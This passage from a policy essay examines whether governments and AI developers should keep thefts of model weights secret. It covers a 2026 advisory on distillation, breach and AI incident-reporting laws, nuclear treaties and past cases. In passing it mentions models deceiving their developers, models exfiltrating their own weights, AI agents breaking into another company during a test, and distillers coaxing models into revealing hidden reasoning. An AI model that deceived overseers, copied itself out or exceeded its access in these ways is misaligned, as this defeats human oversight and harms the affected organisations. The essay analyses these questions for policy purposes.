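American agencies have since publicly recommended a deception. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

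The companies sought the abilities that are most expensive to develop. DeepSeek is said to have used American models' answers to improve its R1 and V3 models in reasoning, writing, legal work and acting as an agent. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models. The agencies also claimed that some operators coaxed models into revealing the reasoning that developers try to hide, which teaches a method as well as an answer. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. It also pointed out that "awareness" is a weaker claim than direction.

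The agencies advised developers to detect unusual use, share intelligence with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists ways to alter answers, such as limiting the depth of the reasoning, reaching correct information by a different route and varying the style. A developer could also switch a suspected distiller to a less capable model without saying so. Secrecy matters because, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, a distiller who knew of the change could find a way around it. Developers should still tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change that affects them.

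This is milder than what the CIA did to Line X. In the agencies' examples, the developer makes its answers less useful as training material without making them false. It hides the downgrade, so the distiller pays for worse data than he thinks he is getting.

Distillers meet the first condition for deception much better than a weight thief does, because they need a constant supply of new answers. SecureWorld reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. Distillers also have less to fear from an open ban, since the agencies say that their systems switch automatically to another route. That makes a quiet downgrade more attractive than a ban. But the advisory describes elaborate quality checks that distillers use to detect countermeasures, so the deception has to fool people who already expect it.

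#### Recommending a deception in public

The advice works only if the target does not notice it being used, yet the agencies published it. One explanation is that they wanted to reach model developers, cloud platforms and the resellers that pass requests between them, and a secret sent to that many companies would probably leak. Publishing also gave away little if the distillers were already checking for countermeasures. The advisory does not reveal which accounts a developer suspects or when it has begun to alter their answers, much as a good encryption method can be public as long as the key is secret.

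Public warnings alone may make distillers doubt their results. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that an April 2026 White House memo told companies that build models by distillation to have little confidence in the results. A distiller who takes this seriously must check more. The Tularosa result only partly supports this, because the warning there had the most effect when real decoys were present. If developers never alter any answers, distillers will eventually discover this and stop worrying.

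Publication also has drawbacks. The advisory lists signs of distillation, such as accounts that run day and night, and distillers can now avoid them. SecureWorld noted that honest heavy users may wonder whether they are getting worse answers. The Next Web objected that an ordinary customer mistaken for a distiller gets worse service and has no way of knowing it.

A detector could easily flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose that a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. The developer would give altered answers to 900 distillers' accounts and about 5,000 honest ones, so roughly 85% of the affected accounts would belong to honest customers. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever distillers are rare and the detector is imperfect. Just Security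 published a different criticism, that technical defences have not changed the incentives of Chinese laboratories and that sanctions and export restrictions are needed.

A developer can do little to mislead a weight thief through its model's answers, because he can query his own copy. This could work only if he also wanted to distil a newer model that he had not managed to steal.

### When the thief starts checking

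Weiss expected the Soviets to reject everything if they discovered the plan, but whether a thief would do so depends on the cost of checking. Suppose he gains 100 from using a genuine item and loses 300 from using a false one, and a reliable check costs 20 per item. If he thinks 5% of what he collects is false, he gains 80 per item on average by using items unchecked and 75 by checking them first, so he does not check. If he learns of the deception and raises his estimate to 30%, he loses 20 on average by using items unchecked but still gains 50 by checking. He will then check everything and keep the genuine items.

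If a check cost 80 instead, then at 30% he would also lose by checking, so he would do best to throw everything away. Weiss was counting on this outcome, which may have been realistic for a country that could not easily examine Western chips. But if a check cost only 1, the thief would check every item even when he thought just 5% were false, and the deception would fail even though he did not suspect it. Testing a stolen model is probably closer to this case. Silence therefore adds little to a plan to feed him sabotaged weights, but more to one that relies on research notes.

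A thief who catches one false item may also recheck everything he took earlier and learn which tests to apply to the next theft. He may work out how the defenders knew what he wanted, which in the Farewell case would have pointed to someone inside Directorate T. A service with an agent to protect might reasonably decide that the deception is not worth the risk.

#### Harm to others

Sabotage can harm people other than the thief. Defective plans for a chemical plant endanger the people who work there, though Weiss does not discuss whether anyone was hurt. A faulty model could cause wider harm, because the thief can copy it to allies, sell it or publish it. Hospitals or power companies in other countries might come to rely on it, and the government that planted the fault could not warn them without exposing the operation.

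Planting false research notes can also mislead the developer's own researchers. The notes are convincing only if they sit where a thief would expect to find real ones, which is where the researchers look too. Researchers who don't know which notes are false may waste months on them, but the more people are told, the more likely it is that the thief's insider is among them. A government also needs the firm's active help to plant false material, as the CIA needed help from American industry, whereas it doesn't need that help just to keep a theft secret.

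Deception can make allies doubt the truth. In 1985, after information about the Farewell documents surfaced in France, Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether the French would share what he gave them. Weiss says this suspicion was wrong, but it led Mitterrand to dismiss Yves Bonnet, the head of the French service. Allies might likewise doubt a government known for planting false models when it privately warned them of a real theft.

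## Laws that require a theft to be reported, and laws that allow delay

A government that wants to keep a weight theft secret usually needs the victim firm to stay silent too, but the firm may be legally required to disclose the theft, as companies are for many kinds of data theft. Most breach laws allow a notification delay, which lets a firm postpone its report at the request of the police or on national security grounds. The newer AI laws mostly don't allow a delay, but they also don't cover most weight thefts.

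### Delays in breach law

California adopted the first American breach notification law in 2002, and every other state has since followed. These laws protect people whose personal information an intruder has acquired, and a federal health privacy rule does the same for patients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, has a similar rule to protect investors. When a listed company judges a cybersecurity incident to be material, meaning important to investors, it must file a public notice under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K.

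| | California breach law | Health privacy rule (45 CFR 164.412) | SEC rule (Form 8-K Item 1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days after discovery | 60 days after discovery at the latest | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material |
| Who can postpone it | A law enforcement agency | A law enforcement official | The US Attorney General |
| Test | Notice would impede a criminal investigation | Notice would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security | Disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety |
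| Longest delay | No fixed limit | Whatever period the official sets in writing, or 30 days if he only asks orally | 120 days in three steps, then only by SEC order |
| Status | In force; the 30-day deadline dates from January 2026 | In force | Took effect in December 2023; a petition in 2025 asked the SEC to rescind it |

The health rule requires a hospital to wait once an official has asked in the proper form. The SEC's rule only permits a company to wait, so the Attorney General cannot use it to stop one from announcing a theft. Asking for a delay does not extend the four-day deadline, so the company must still file on time if the Attorney General has refused or not answered.

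Guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023) explain how the Attorney General decides whether a company may delay disclosure. The test is whether disclosing the incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself was. The department expects few delays, because a company can usually describe an incident in general terms without doing harm.

Several situations in the guidelines match the counterintelligence reasons for silence. A company may be repairing a critical system, and the repair would suffer if the intruder learned that the company knew about the intrusion. An announcement may expose a confidential source, and the guidelines treat this risk as higher when the company learned of the incident only from a government agency. The government may also be preparing to arrest the hackers or seize their servers, as the FBI hoped to do with REvil. The guidelines do not list deceiving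 the thief as a reason for delay, though a request could perhaps rest on the general heading of national security information.

The Attorney General can postpone part of a disclosure and let the rest go ahead. A developer might then announce a network break-in on time but temporarily leave out the theft of the weights. That would hide the loss from investors and rivals, but the thief would still learn that the company had detected the break-in.

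The 120 days consist of up to 30 days, up to 30 more and, in extraordinary circumstances, a final period of up to 60, which only a risk to national security can justify. That is probably long enough to map an intrusion and evict the intruder, and it would also cover the 68 days that OPM spent watching its first intruder. But an agent inside the thief's laboratory may need protection for the rest of his life, so a government with such a source would have to ask the SEC for an order allowing further delay.

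The rule's future is uncertain. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists comments that consumer groups, a bank and a manufacturers' association submitted between May and July 2025 on the proposal to rescind it. The petition does not suspend the rule, but if the SEC rescinded it, the Attorney General's delay would end too, because listed companies would no longer have this deadline to postpone.

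### AT&T, 2024

AT&T is the clearest public example of delayed reporting because the notice it eventually filed gave the dates of its delays. Between 14 and 25 April 2024, hackers copied records of calls and text messages from an AT&T workspace on an outside cloud platform. The records covered nearly all of the company's wireless customers, mostly for six months of 2022. They showed which numbers had been in contact, but not the content of the calls or messages.

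AT&T learned on 19 April that a hacker claimed to have its call logs, and by its own account the copying continued for six more days. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June. AT&T filed its notice on 12 July, 84 days after it first heard of the theft, and said the police had caught at least one person.

The notice did not explain why disclosure would have been dangerous. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the FBI believed the hackers had taken months of its agents' call logs, and that it had rushed to protect the identities of informants. If so, foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs could have learned from an announcement in May that someone held a list of the numbers FBI agents had called.

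The delay could only have kept other people from learning that the file existed and trying to get it, because the thief already knew he had been found out. Wired reported that AT&T paid him roughly $370,000 in May to delete the data, weeks before the public heard about the theft. The same reasoning would apply if criminals stole a model's weights to sell them, because an announcement would alert potential buyers. It applies much less to a state that steals a model for its own use.

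Other companies have also used the delay. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the government had invoked it "several times" by June 2024, within six months of the rule taking effect. Outsiders learn of a delay only if the company later mentions it.

### Why breach law mostly misses stolen weights

California's law covers a person's name combined with something like a bank account, identity or medical record, as well as login details. It does not list model weights. Models can memorise small parts of their training data, so a lawyer might argue that a stolen model contains some personal information, but the argument would be weak for most people in the data. The health rule covers only patient information. Weights are a trade secret, and an American company that loses a trade secret has no general duty to tell anyone.

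The SEC's rule does not depend on what the thief took, so it could cover weights, but it applies only to listed companies. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed, but OpenAI and Anthropic began building frontier models while they were private. A listed company has to report a theft only if it judges the theft to be material. Materiality seems hard to deny for a firm whose main product is the stolen model, but a company the size of Alphabet could more easily argue that one stolen model would not much change its results.

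If a thief copies customers' names and passwords along with the weights, breach law requires the developer to write to those customers. The letter need not mention the model, but the thief can learn from it that the company has discovered the break-in. In California, police can ask for a delay, but only for the sake of a criminal investigation. The state's law has no provision for protecting an intelligence source.

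None of these rules covers a theft that a government knows about and the firm does not. Under a 2015 directive, American intelligence agencies have a duty to warn of threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone, but an agency may waive this duty to protect sources and methods. They have no similar duty to warn a company that someone has copied its model.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that mention model weights. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to report any "critical safety incident". Such incidents include unauthorised access to, modification of, or "exfiltration of, the model weights of a frontier model", but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The same clause appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible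 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315.

The condition at the end excludes nearly every theft at the time it happens. If a foreign service copied a developer's best model, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states until the theft had injured somebody. All three laws also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the risk comes from something that is already a critical safety incident. A threat from a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone therefore does not trigger this rule.

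Three other kinds of incident are reportable. Two also require harm, and the third involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The third might cover a model that copied its own weights out of the company, but it would not cover an ordinary theft by a person.

New York's first bill, as the New York State Senate published it, listed "theft, misappropriation" and several other ways of losing weights, and required a report to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. A theft was reportable even if nobody had been hurt, as long as it was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The legislature passed the bill with the theft clause included, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.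 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it uses California's wording. A government's theft of a model able to help build weapons would probably have been reportable under the first bill but is not under the final law.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise all three laws for this in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and found that even that break-in might not be reportable. They argue that incidents should be reported before mass harm occurs, while a government can still learn from the report, and that model theft should be reportable even if it has caused no harm. The case is strong for weights in particular, because the harm may come months later in another country,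 where the developer cannot connect it with the theft.

Secrecy can make this worse. Suppose a foreign service steals a model in March and uses it in October for a cyberattack on a hospital, and a patient dies as a result. A developer that knew about both the theft and the attack would have to report to New York within 72 hours of having reason to believe they were connected. But the evidence may belong to an intelligence agency that is keeping the theft secret, in which case the developer would have no duty to report because it would not know there was anything to report.

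The laws also limit what a developer can say while it keeps a theft secret. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it complies with its own published safety framework, which has to cover the security of unreleased weights. A company that says nothing about a theft probably does not violate these rules, but one that tells the public its security has held, as part of a cover story agreed with an intelligence agency, may be breaking state law.

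Employees could also reveal a theft that a developer keeps secret. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, developers may not stop staff who handle safety incidents from disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such an employee could take an unreported theft to the Attorney General of Illinois, but it is unclear whether the theft alone would amount to a specific danger.

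### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those developers. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or a disrupted power grid, so a theft alone would not clearly qualify.

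The code of practice that accompanies the Act fills the gap. Developers sign it voluntarily as a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. It lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among serious cybersecurity breaches, which covers both theft and a model copying itself out. Signatories must send an initial report within five days of learning of the breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, but Meta refused. The Act's duties on these developers began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later.

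An American developer that lost its weights could therefore have to tell the EU's AI Office within five days, even though no general American law requires it to tell the US government. An American agency could ask the developer to wait, but its request would not suspend the European duty, and neither the Act nor the code has a provision like the Attorney General's delay. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, but it can pass information to national authorities within the EU and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, to other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. They count this as a benefit for the United States, which could learn things from the AI Office that it would not learn under its own laws. Such sharing also means that more people in more countries know about the theft, which is a drawback for an intelligence service protecting an agent.

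### Telling a government and telling the public

All the AI rules above send reports to officials. None of them requires the developer to tell the public.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public can see | Is theft alone reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No |
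| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Anonymised annual summary from 2029 | No |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Five days after awareness | The European AI Office | Nothing automatic | Yes, if the breach is serious |

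All three American laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's official page for these reports, says developers can submit them confidentially. The annual summaries must leave out anything that would compromise national security. Because they cover only a handful of developers, people would try to guess the victim if a summary recorded a single theft of weights that year, so the state might have reason to omit the theft.

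Officials in California and Illinois may send these reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must strongly consider the national security risks when they do. CalMatters (2025) reported that companies may have details redacted as trade secrets even in the copies that legislators see. Under these laws, a state office can hold a report of a stolen model without telling the public or the federal government. This helps keep the theft secret, but it may leave the report with people who can do little about a foreign intelligence service.

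The developer must report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether its own internal use of the model was involved. A leaked report of this kind would reveal less than an investigator's file, but it could still tip off the thief.

None of the three laws lets a federal agency postpone a report to the state. A federal rule could eventually take their place, because each law allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal requirement. New York would still require a copy of every report when it goes to the federal authorities. California would not necessarily receive one, which a counterintelligence service would prefer if it wanted as few people as possible to know about the theft.

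### The unfinished federal rule

Such a federal rule may already be in development. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires CISA to write a rule under which certain companies in critical infrastructure must report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the Act's October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and postponed it until May 2026. Companies don't have to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect.

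The proposal covers companies above a certain size in sixteen sectors, including information technology, so it would probably apply to the large AI developers, though it does not mention model weights. Reportable events include a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems. An intruder copying a frontier model over the network would almost certainly qualify, even if nobody was injured. It is less clear whether an insider carrying the weights out on a drive would.

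CIRCIA would also suit a government that wanted to learn of a theft and keep it secret. The Act exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and restricts their use against the company that sent them. CISA would share them with other federal agencies, so the FBI could learn of a theft within days. A final rule along these lines would be the closest thing in American law to a general duty to report weight theft.

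Some developers may already have a narrower duty. Pentagon contractors that hold controlled defence information must report a cyber incident affecting it to the Defense Department within 72 hours. This rule would cover a theft of weights only if the intruder also reached that information, or if the weights themselves counted as controlled defence information.

### Duties between states

The laws described so far bind companies. Treaties would determine whether a state that knows of a theft must tell other states, and the closest precedents come from nuclear law.

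The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material has been in force since 1987. Under Article 5, a state that learns of a theft of nuclear material, or of a credible threat of one, must take appropriate steps to inform other states that "appear to it to be concerned" as soon as possible. Where appropriate, it must also inform international organisations. The states concerned then exchange information to help recover the material.

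This is weaker than it looks. The state that discovers the theft decides who is concerned. Under Article 6, no state has to provide information that its own law forbids it to share or that would jeopardise its security. A government could rely on that to protect a source inside the gang that stole the material. The convention also covers only material for peaceful purposes, so it excludes theft from a weapons programme.

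The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is stricter. States adopted it in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union did not announce until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. A state must immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country that an accident may physically affect, and must report the accident's time, exact location and nature. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

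| | Theft of nuclear material | Nuclear accident | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a thief who might be warned? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who must be told? | States that appear concerned | States that may be physically affected, and the IAEA | Nobody, under any treaty |
| Is there an exception for security? | Yes, in Article 6 | Accidents with weapons are outside the duty | Not applicable |
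| Could others find out for themselves? | Perhaps, if the material crosses a border | Yes, from the radiation | Only by spying, or if the thief uses the model openly |
| Can the loss be undone? | Yes, if someone recovers the material | No, but neighbours can protect people | No |

Weight theft resembles the theft of nuclear material more than it resembles a reactor accident, because in both kinds of theft a warning to many governments may reach the thief. Sharing news of stolen nuclear material can help recover it, but nobody can take back a copied file. A duty to share news of stolen weights would have to rest on protection, as it does for accidents. A country that knew a hostile state had a powerful hacking model could strengthen the cyber defenses of its hospitals and power companies, much as a country downwind of a damaged reactor can hand out iodine tablets. The accident convention can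 be strict partly because an accident has no culprit whom the notice would help, and partly because other countries would detect the fallout anyway. A weight theft does have a culprit whom a notice could help, and it produces no fallout that would reveal it to other countries.

No treaty appears to require a state to tell another about a theft of weights. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 only allows a state to send information to another on its own initiative and to ask that it be kept confidential. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, encourages its members to exchange information, but does not oblige them to apply the convention to activities that protect national security. A state that hides a theft may still break a promise to an ally.

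## What silence costs others, and telling only some of them

Few laws require a government to disclose a weight theft, so the people harmed by its silence usually have no say in the decision. How much they are harmed depends on what they would have done with a warning.

Other developers could make the most use of a warning. As an invented example, suppose that the group that stole one company's model has a 10% chance each month of succeeding against each of four others. In six months of silence it would steal about 1.9 more models on average. If a private warning cut the monthly chance to 5%, the average would fall to about 1.1. A warning to four companies need not reach the public, so this harm can be prevented with the least loss of secrecy. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information to detect distillation, a related problem, according to The Straits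 Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, and a draft House bill encouraged the government to help set up a centre for such sharing. News of stolen weights would have to be shared with fewer people because of the risk from insiders.

A warning would give the people who defend hospitals, banks and power companies time to prepare. The House Homeland Security Committee recounts that in September 2026 an American developer tested the newest openly published model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI. The developer found that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concluded that nobody should still assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity. A state that steals an unreleased American model erases that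 lead at once, while a bank that hasn't been warned keeps planning around it. The warning would mainly add urgency, because the bank should already be doing most of what it would prompt, such as installing updates quickly and retiring old machines.

An ally that does not know about the theft may keep selling the thief the chips needed to use the model widely. If the ally later learns that Washington knew, it may share less of its own intelligence.

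Legislators have less reason to demand better security from AI companies when they don't know of any thefts. A government can avoid much of this problem by briefing them in secret. The committees that investigated Chinese models, for example, received classified briefings and held closed-door meetings with federal agencies.

The public can do the least with the news, since people have no passwords to change when a model's weights are stolen. But if the theft stays secret, they can't judge whether the company and the government protected the model well, or whether the government's policy towards the thief makes sense.

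### EternalBlue: a warning to one company

The best-known attempt to limit the damage from a theft by privately telling one party involved EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that the Tularosa participants used. It came from the NSA, which had used it for more than five years, according to a May 2017 Washington Post report. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker take over a machine without its user opening or clicking anything.

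In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA hacking tools and offered them for sale. According to The Washington Post, after the NSA learned that its EternalBlue tool had been stolen, it told Microsoft about the flaw the tool exploited. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which let anyone use it.

On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and the health service estimated that the trusts cancelled some 19,000 appointments. In late June a second worm, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. The White House later put its damage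 at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

The private warning gave owners a month to protect their machines before the tool became public. Microsoft's notice did not credit anyone for reporting the flaw, so the NSA's part stayed hidden for a while. But once the fix shipped on 14 March, a thief who held EternalBlue could see that Microsoft had found the flaw. This may be why the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, when it was already losing its value, but their motive remains unknown.

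Many owners did not install the fix despite the warning. The security company Kaspersky estimated that about 98% of the machines WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which the March fix was available. Older systems such as Windows XP no longer received free updates, and Microsoft released a fix for them only after the outbreak had started. Owners who had installed the fix could still be harmed by others who had not, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter machines that had the fix.

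The case suggests that a public warning would have added only a little to the private one. Microsoft rated the flaw as critical, but it gives that rating to many flaws, and administrators did not know in March that thieves held a working weapon. Some might have hurried if they had known. But the Shadow Brokers' publication made that public, and four weeks later enough machines were still unprotected to allow a worldwide outbreak.

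A company cannot release a fix for a stolen model, but it can use its own copy to search widely used software for the flaws the thief would find. It could report them to the software's makers as ordinary security research, without disclosing the theft. This would be much more work than repairing one flaw in Windows and, like that repair, would not protect owners who do not install the fixes.

### The leaked list of Afghan applicants

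From 2023 to 2025, Britain kept a leak of personal data secret, even from the people in most danger. In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's systems, believing it held about 150 entries. It held the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, most of them because they had worked with British forces. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook.

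Journalists had heard about it too, and the ministry went to the High Court. It argued that if the Taliban learned the list existed, they would look for it and use it to hunt down the applicants. On 1 September 2023 a judge granted a superinjunction, an order that forbids people even to mention that the order exists. It bound everyone, not only the journalists who had the story, and it lasted 683 days.

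Almost none of the applicants knew. The government thought up to 100,000 people, including relatives, might be at risk. In April 2024 it opened a secret route to Britain for those it judged most exposed. By July 2025 about 4,500 people had arrived or were on their way, and the ministry expected the scheme to cost about £850 million. Everyone else on the list lost the chance to move house, change their phone numbers or hide. Parliament could not debate the scheme or its cost. The government briefed John Healey, then the opposition's defence spokesman, in December 2023, but it did not brief the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

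Judges examined the secrecy order repeatedly. Mr Justice Chamberlain decided to lift it in May 2024, but the Court of Appeal kept it in force. In January 2025 Healey, by then defence secretary, asked Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of defence intelligence, to review the danger. Rimmer concluded that the Taliban probably already had much of the information from other sources, and that being on the list was unlikely by itself to make someone a target. He also thought that the court order and the secret scheme might have made the list seem more valuable than it was. Chamberlain ended the order on 15 July 2025.

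Rimmer wrote almost two years after the ministry's first decision, when he could see how the Taliban had behaved, so his conclusions do not prove that the early fear was unreasonable. Some people also dispute them. In research submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in October 2025, nearly fifty Afghans affected by the leak reported that the Taliban had killed relatives or colleagues because of it, though a survey cannot establish whether the killers had used the list.

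Like AT&T, the ministry was keeping the news from people who might go looking for the data, so the case is more relevant to thefts by criminals who would sell the weights than to thefts by a state that would keep them. But it is a rare public record of what happens to such a secret over time. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary when the ministry discovered the leak, later recalled asking for an ordinary injunction of about four months. The order lasted more than five times as long, and the full reassessment came only after a change of government.

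### When the government to be warned may be the thief

A government that warns another government about a weight theft may be warning the thief, which the NSA had no reason to fear when it told Microsoft about EternalBlue. The risk has become a practical problem because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

In 2024 American officials went to talks in Switzerland hoping to agree on an emergency line, but their Chinese counterparts dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Alarm in both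 capitals over Mythos revived the idea of an emergency line in the spring of 2026. In September the two governments held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They announced the channel later that month, during President Xi's state visit.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical official texts. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

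The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had accidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a notice when an AI agent breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson added deliberate attacks that use AI. Weight theft fits none of these well, because no AI system has yet malfunctioned or attacked anyone when the weights are stolen. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents to it, which American law does not generally require for weight theft.

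If a theft did count, Washington would have to estimate the chance p that Beijing was behind it. Let B be the benefit of warning an innocent Beijing, which could then guard its own laboratories and hospitals, and C the cost of tipping off a guilty one. Warning is worthwhile if

(1 − p)B > pC, that is, if p < B / (B + C)

If tipping off a guilty government does three times as much harm as warning an innocent one does good, Washington should notify Beijing only when it puts the chance of Chinese guilt below 25%. Its estimate would seldom start that low after the theft of an American model, since most of the public concern in Washington is about China. Evidence that a criminal gang had the weights could lower the estimate. But the benefit of a warning may be small or even negative, because an innocent Beijing that learns a gang holds a frontier model may get a copy for itself.

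If the gang uses the stolen American model to attack a Chinese hospital, Chinese investigators who recognise the model from its behaviour but know of no theft could conclude that the United States is responsible. Christopher LaRoche warned about this kind of misreading in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises his argument that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. The case for using the channel becomes strong once a stolen model is attacking people in China and Washington is fairly sure that Beijing did not take it.

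The same difficulty arises in the other direction. If a Chinese state laboratory stole an American model and then lost control of it, giving Washington a full warning would mean admitting the theft. Both governments would find the channel easier to use if they could describe what a system was doing without disclosing where it came from. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

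The channel has few public rules. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads on relations with China, said in November that either country should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. EconoTimes noted on 17 November that neither government had published who would staff the channel, what they must report or what should follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

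The Taiwanese news site UDN reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the second AI dialogue would take place on the 27th. Neither government appears to have published an account of it. Trust was low that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described new friction over American limits on advanced chips and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

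#### Telling an international body

A government can also give its intelligence to an international organisation that keeps it confidential. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this in a 2019 article, *The Disclosure Dilemma*, and a 2020 book, *Secrets in Global Governance*. They argue that a state that knows another is breaking the rules often wants to report it but holds back because the report could expose its sources. An organisation eases this problem if it can act on secret material without sharing it with its wider membership.

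A study of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which improved its handling of secret material in the 1990s, used new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency. It found that states shared more once the agency could protect what it received, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. In a closed meeting in February 1993, for instance, the agency showed its governing board American satellite photographs of North Korean sites.

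The finding is limited because the agency changed its procedures soon after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. The discovery gave states another reason to share more, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the new procedures. Carnegie and Carson also see drawbacks, since the states with the best intelligence gain quiet influence over the organisation and outsiders see less of its work.

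The International Atomic Energy Agency can receive intelligence from governments, but no AI body appears to have a similar arrangement for stolen models. Such a body could also do less with a report. The agency can ask to inspect a suspect site for nuclear material, whereas stolen weights could be on any storage device in the country. The AI body could still warn other developers without naming the country that supplied the information, which would help a government whose best source is an agent or an ally.

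### Counterintelligence as an excuse

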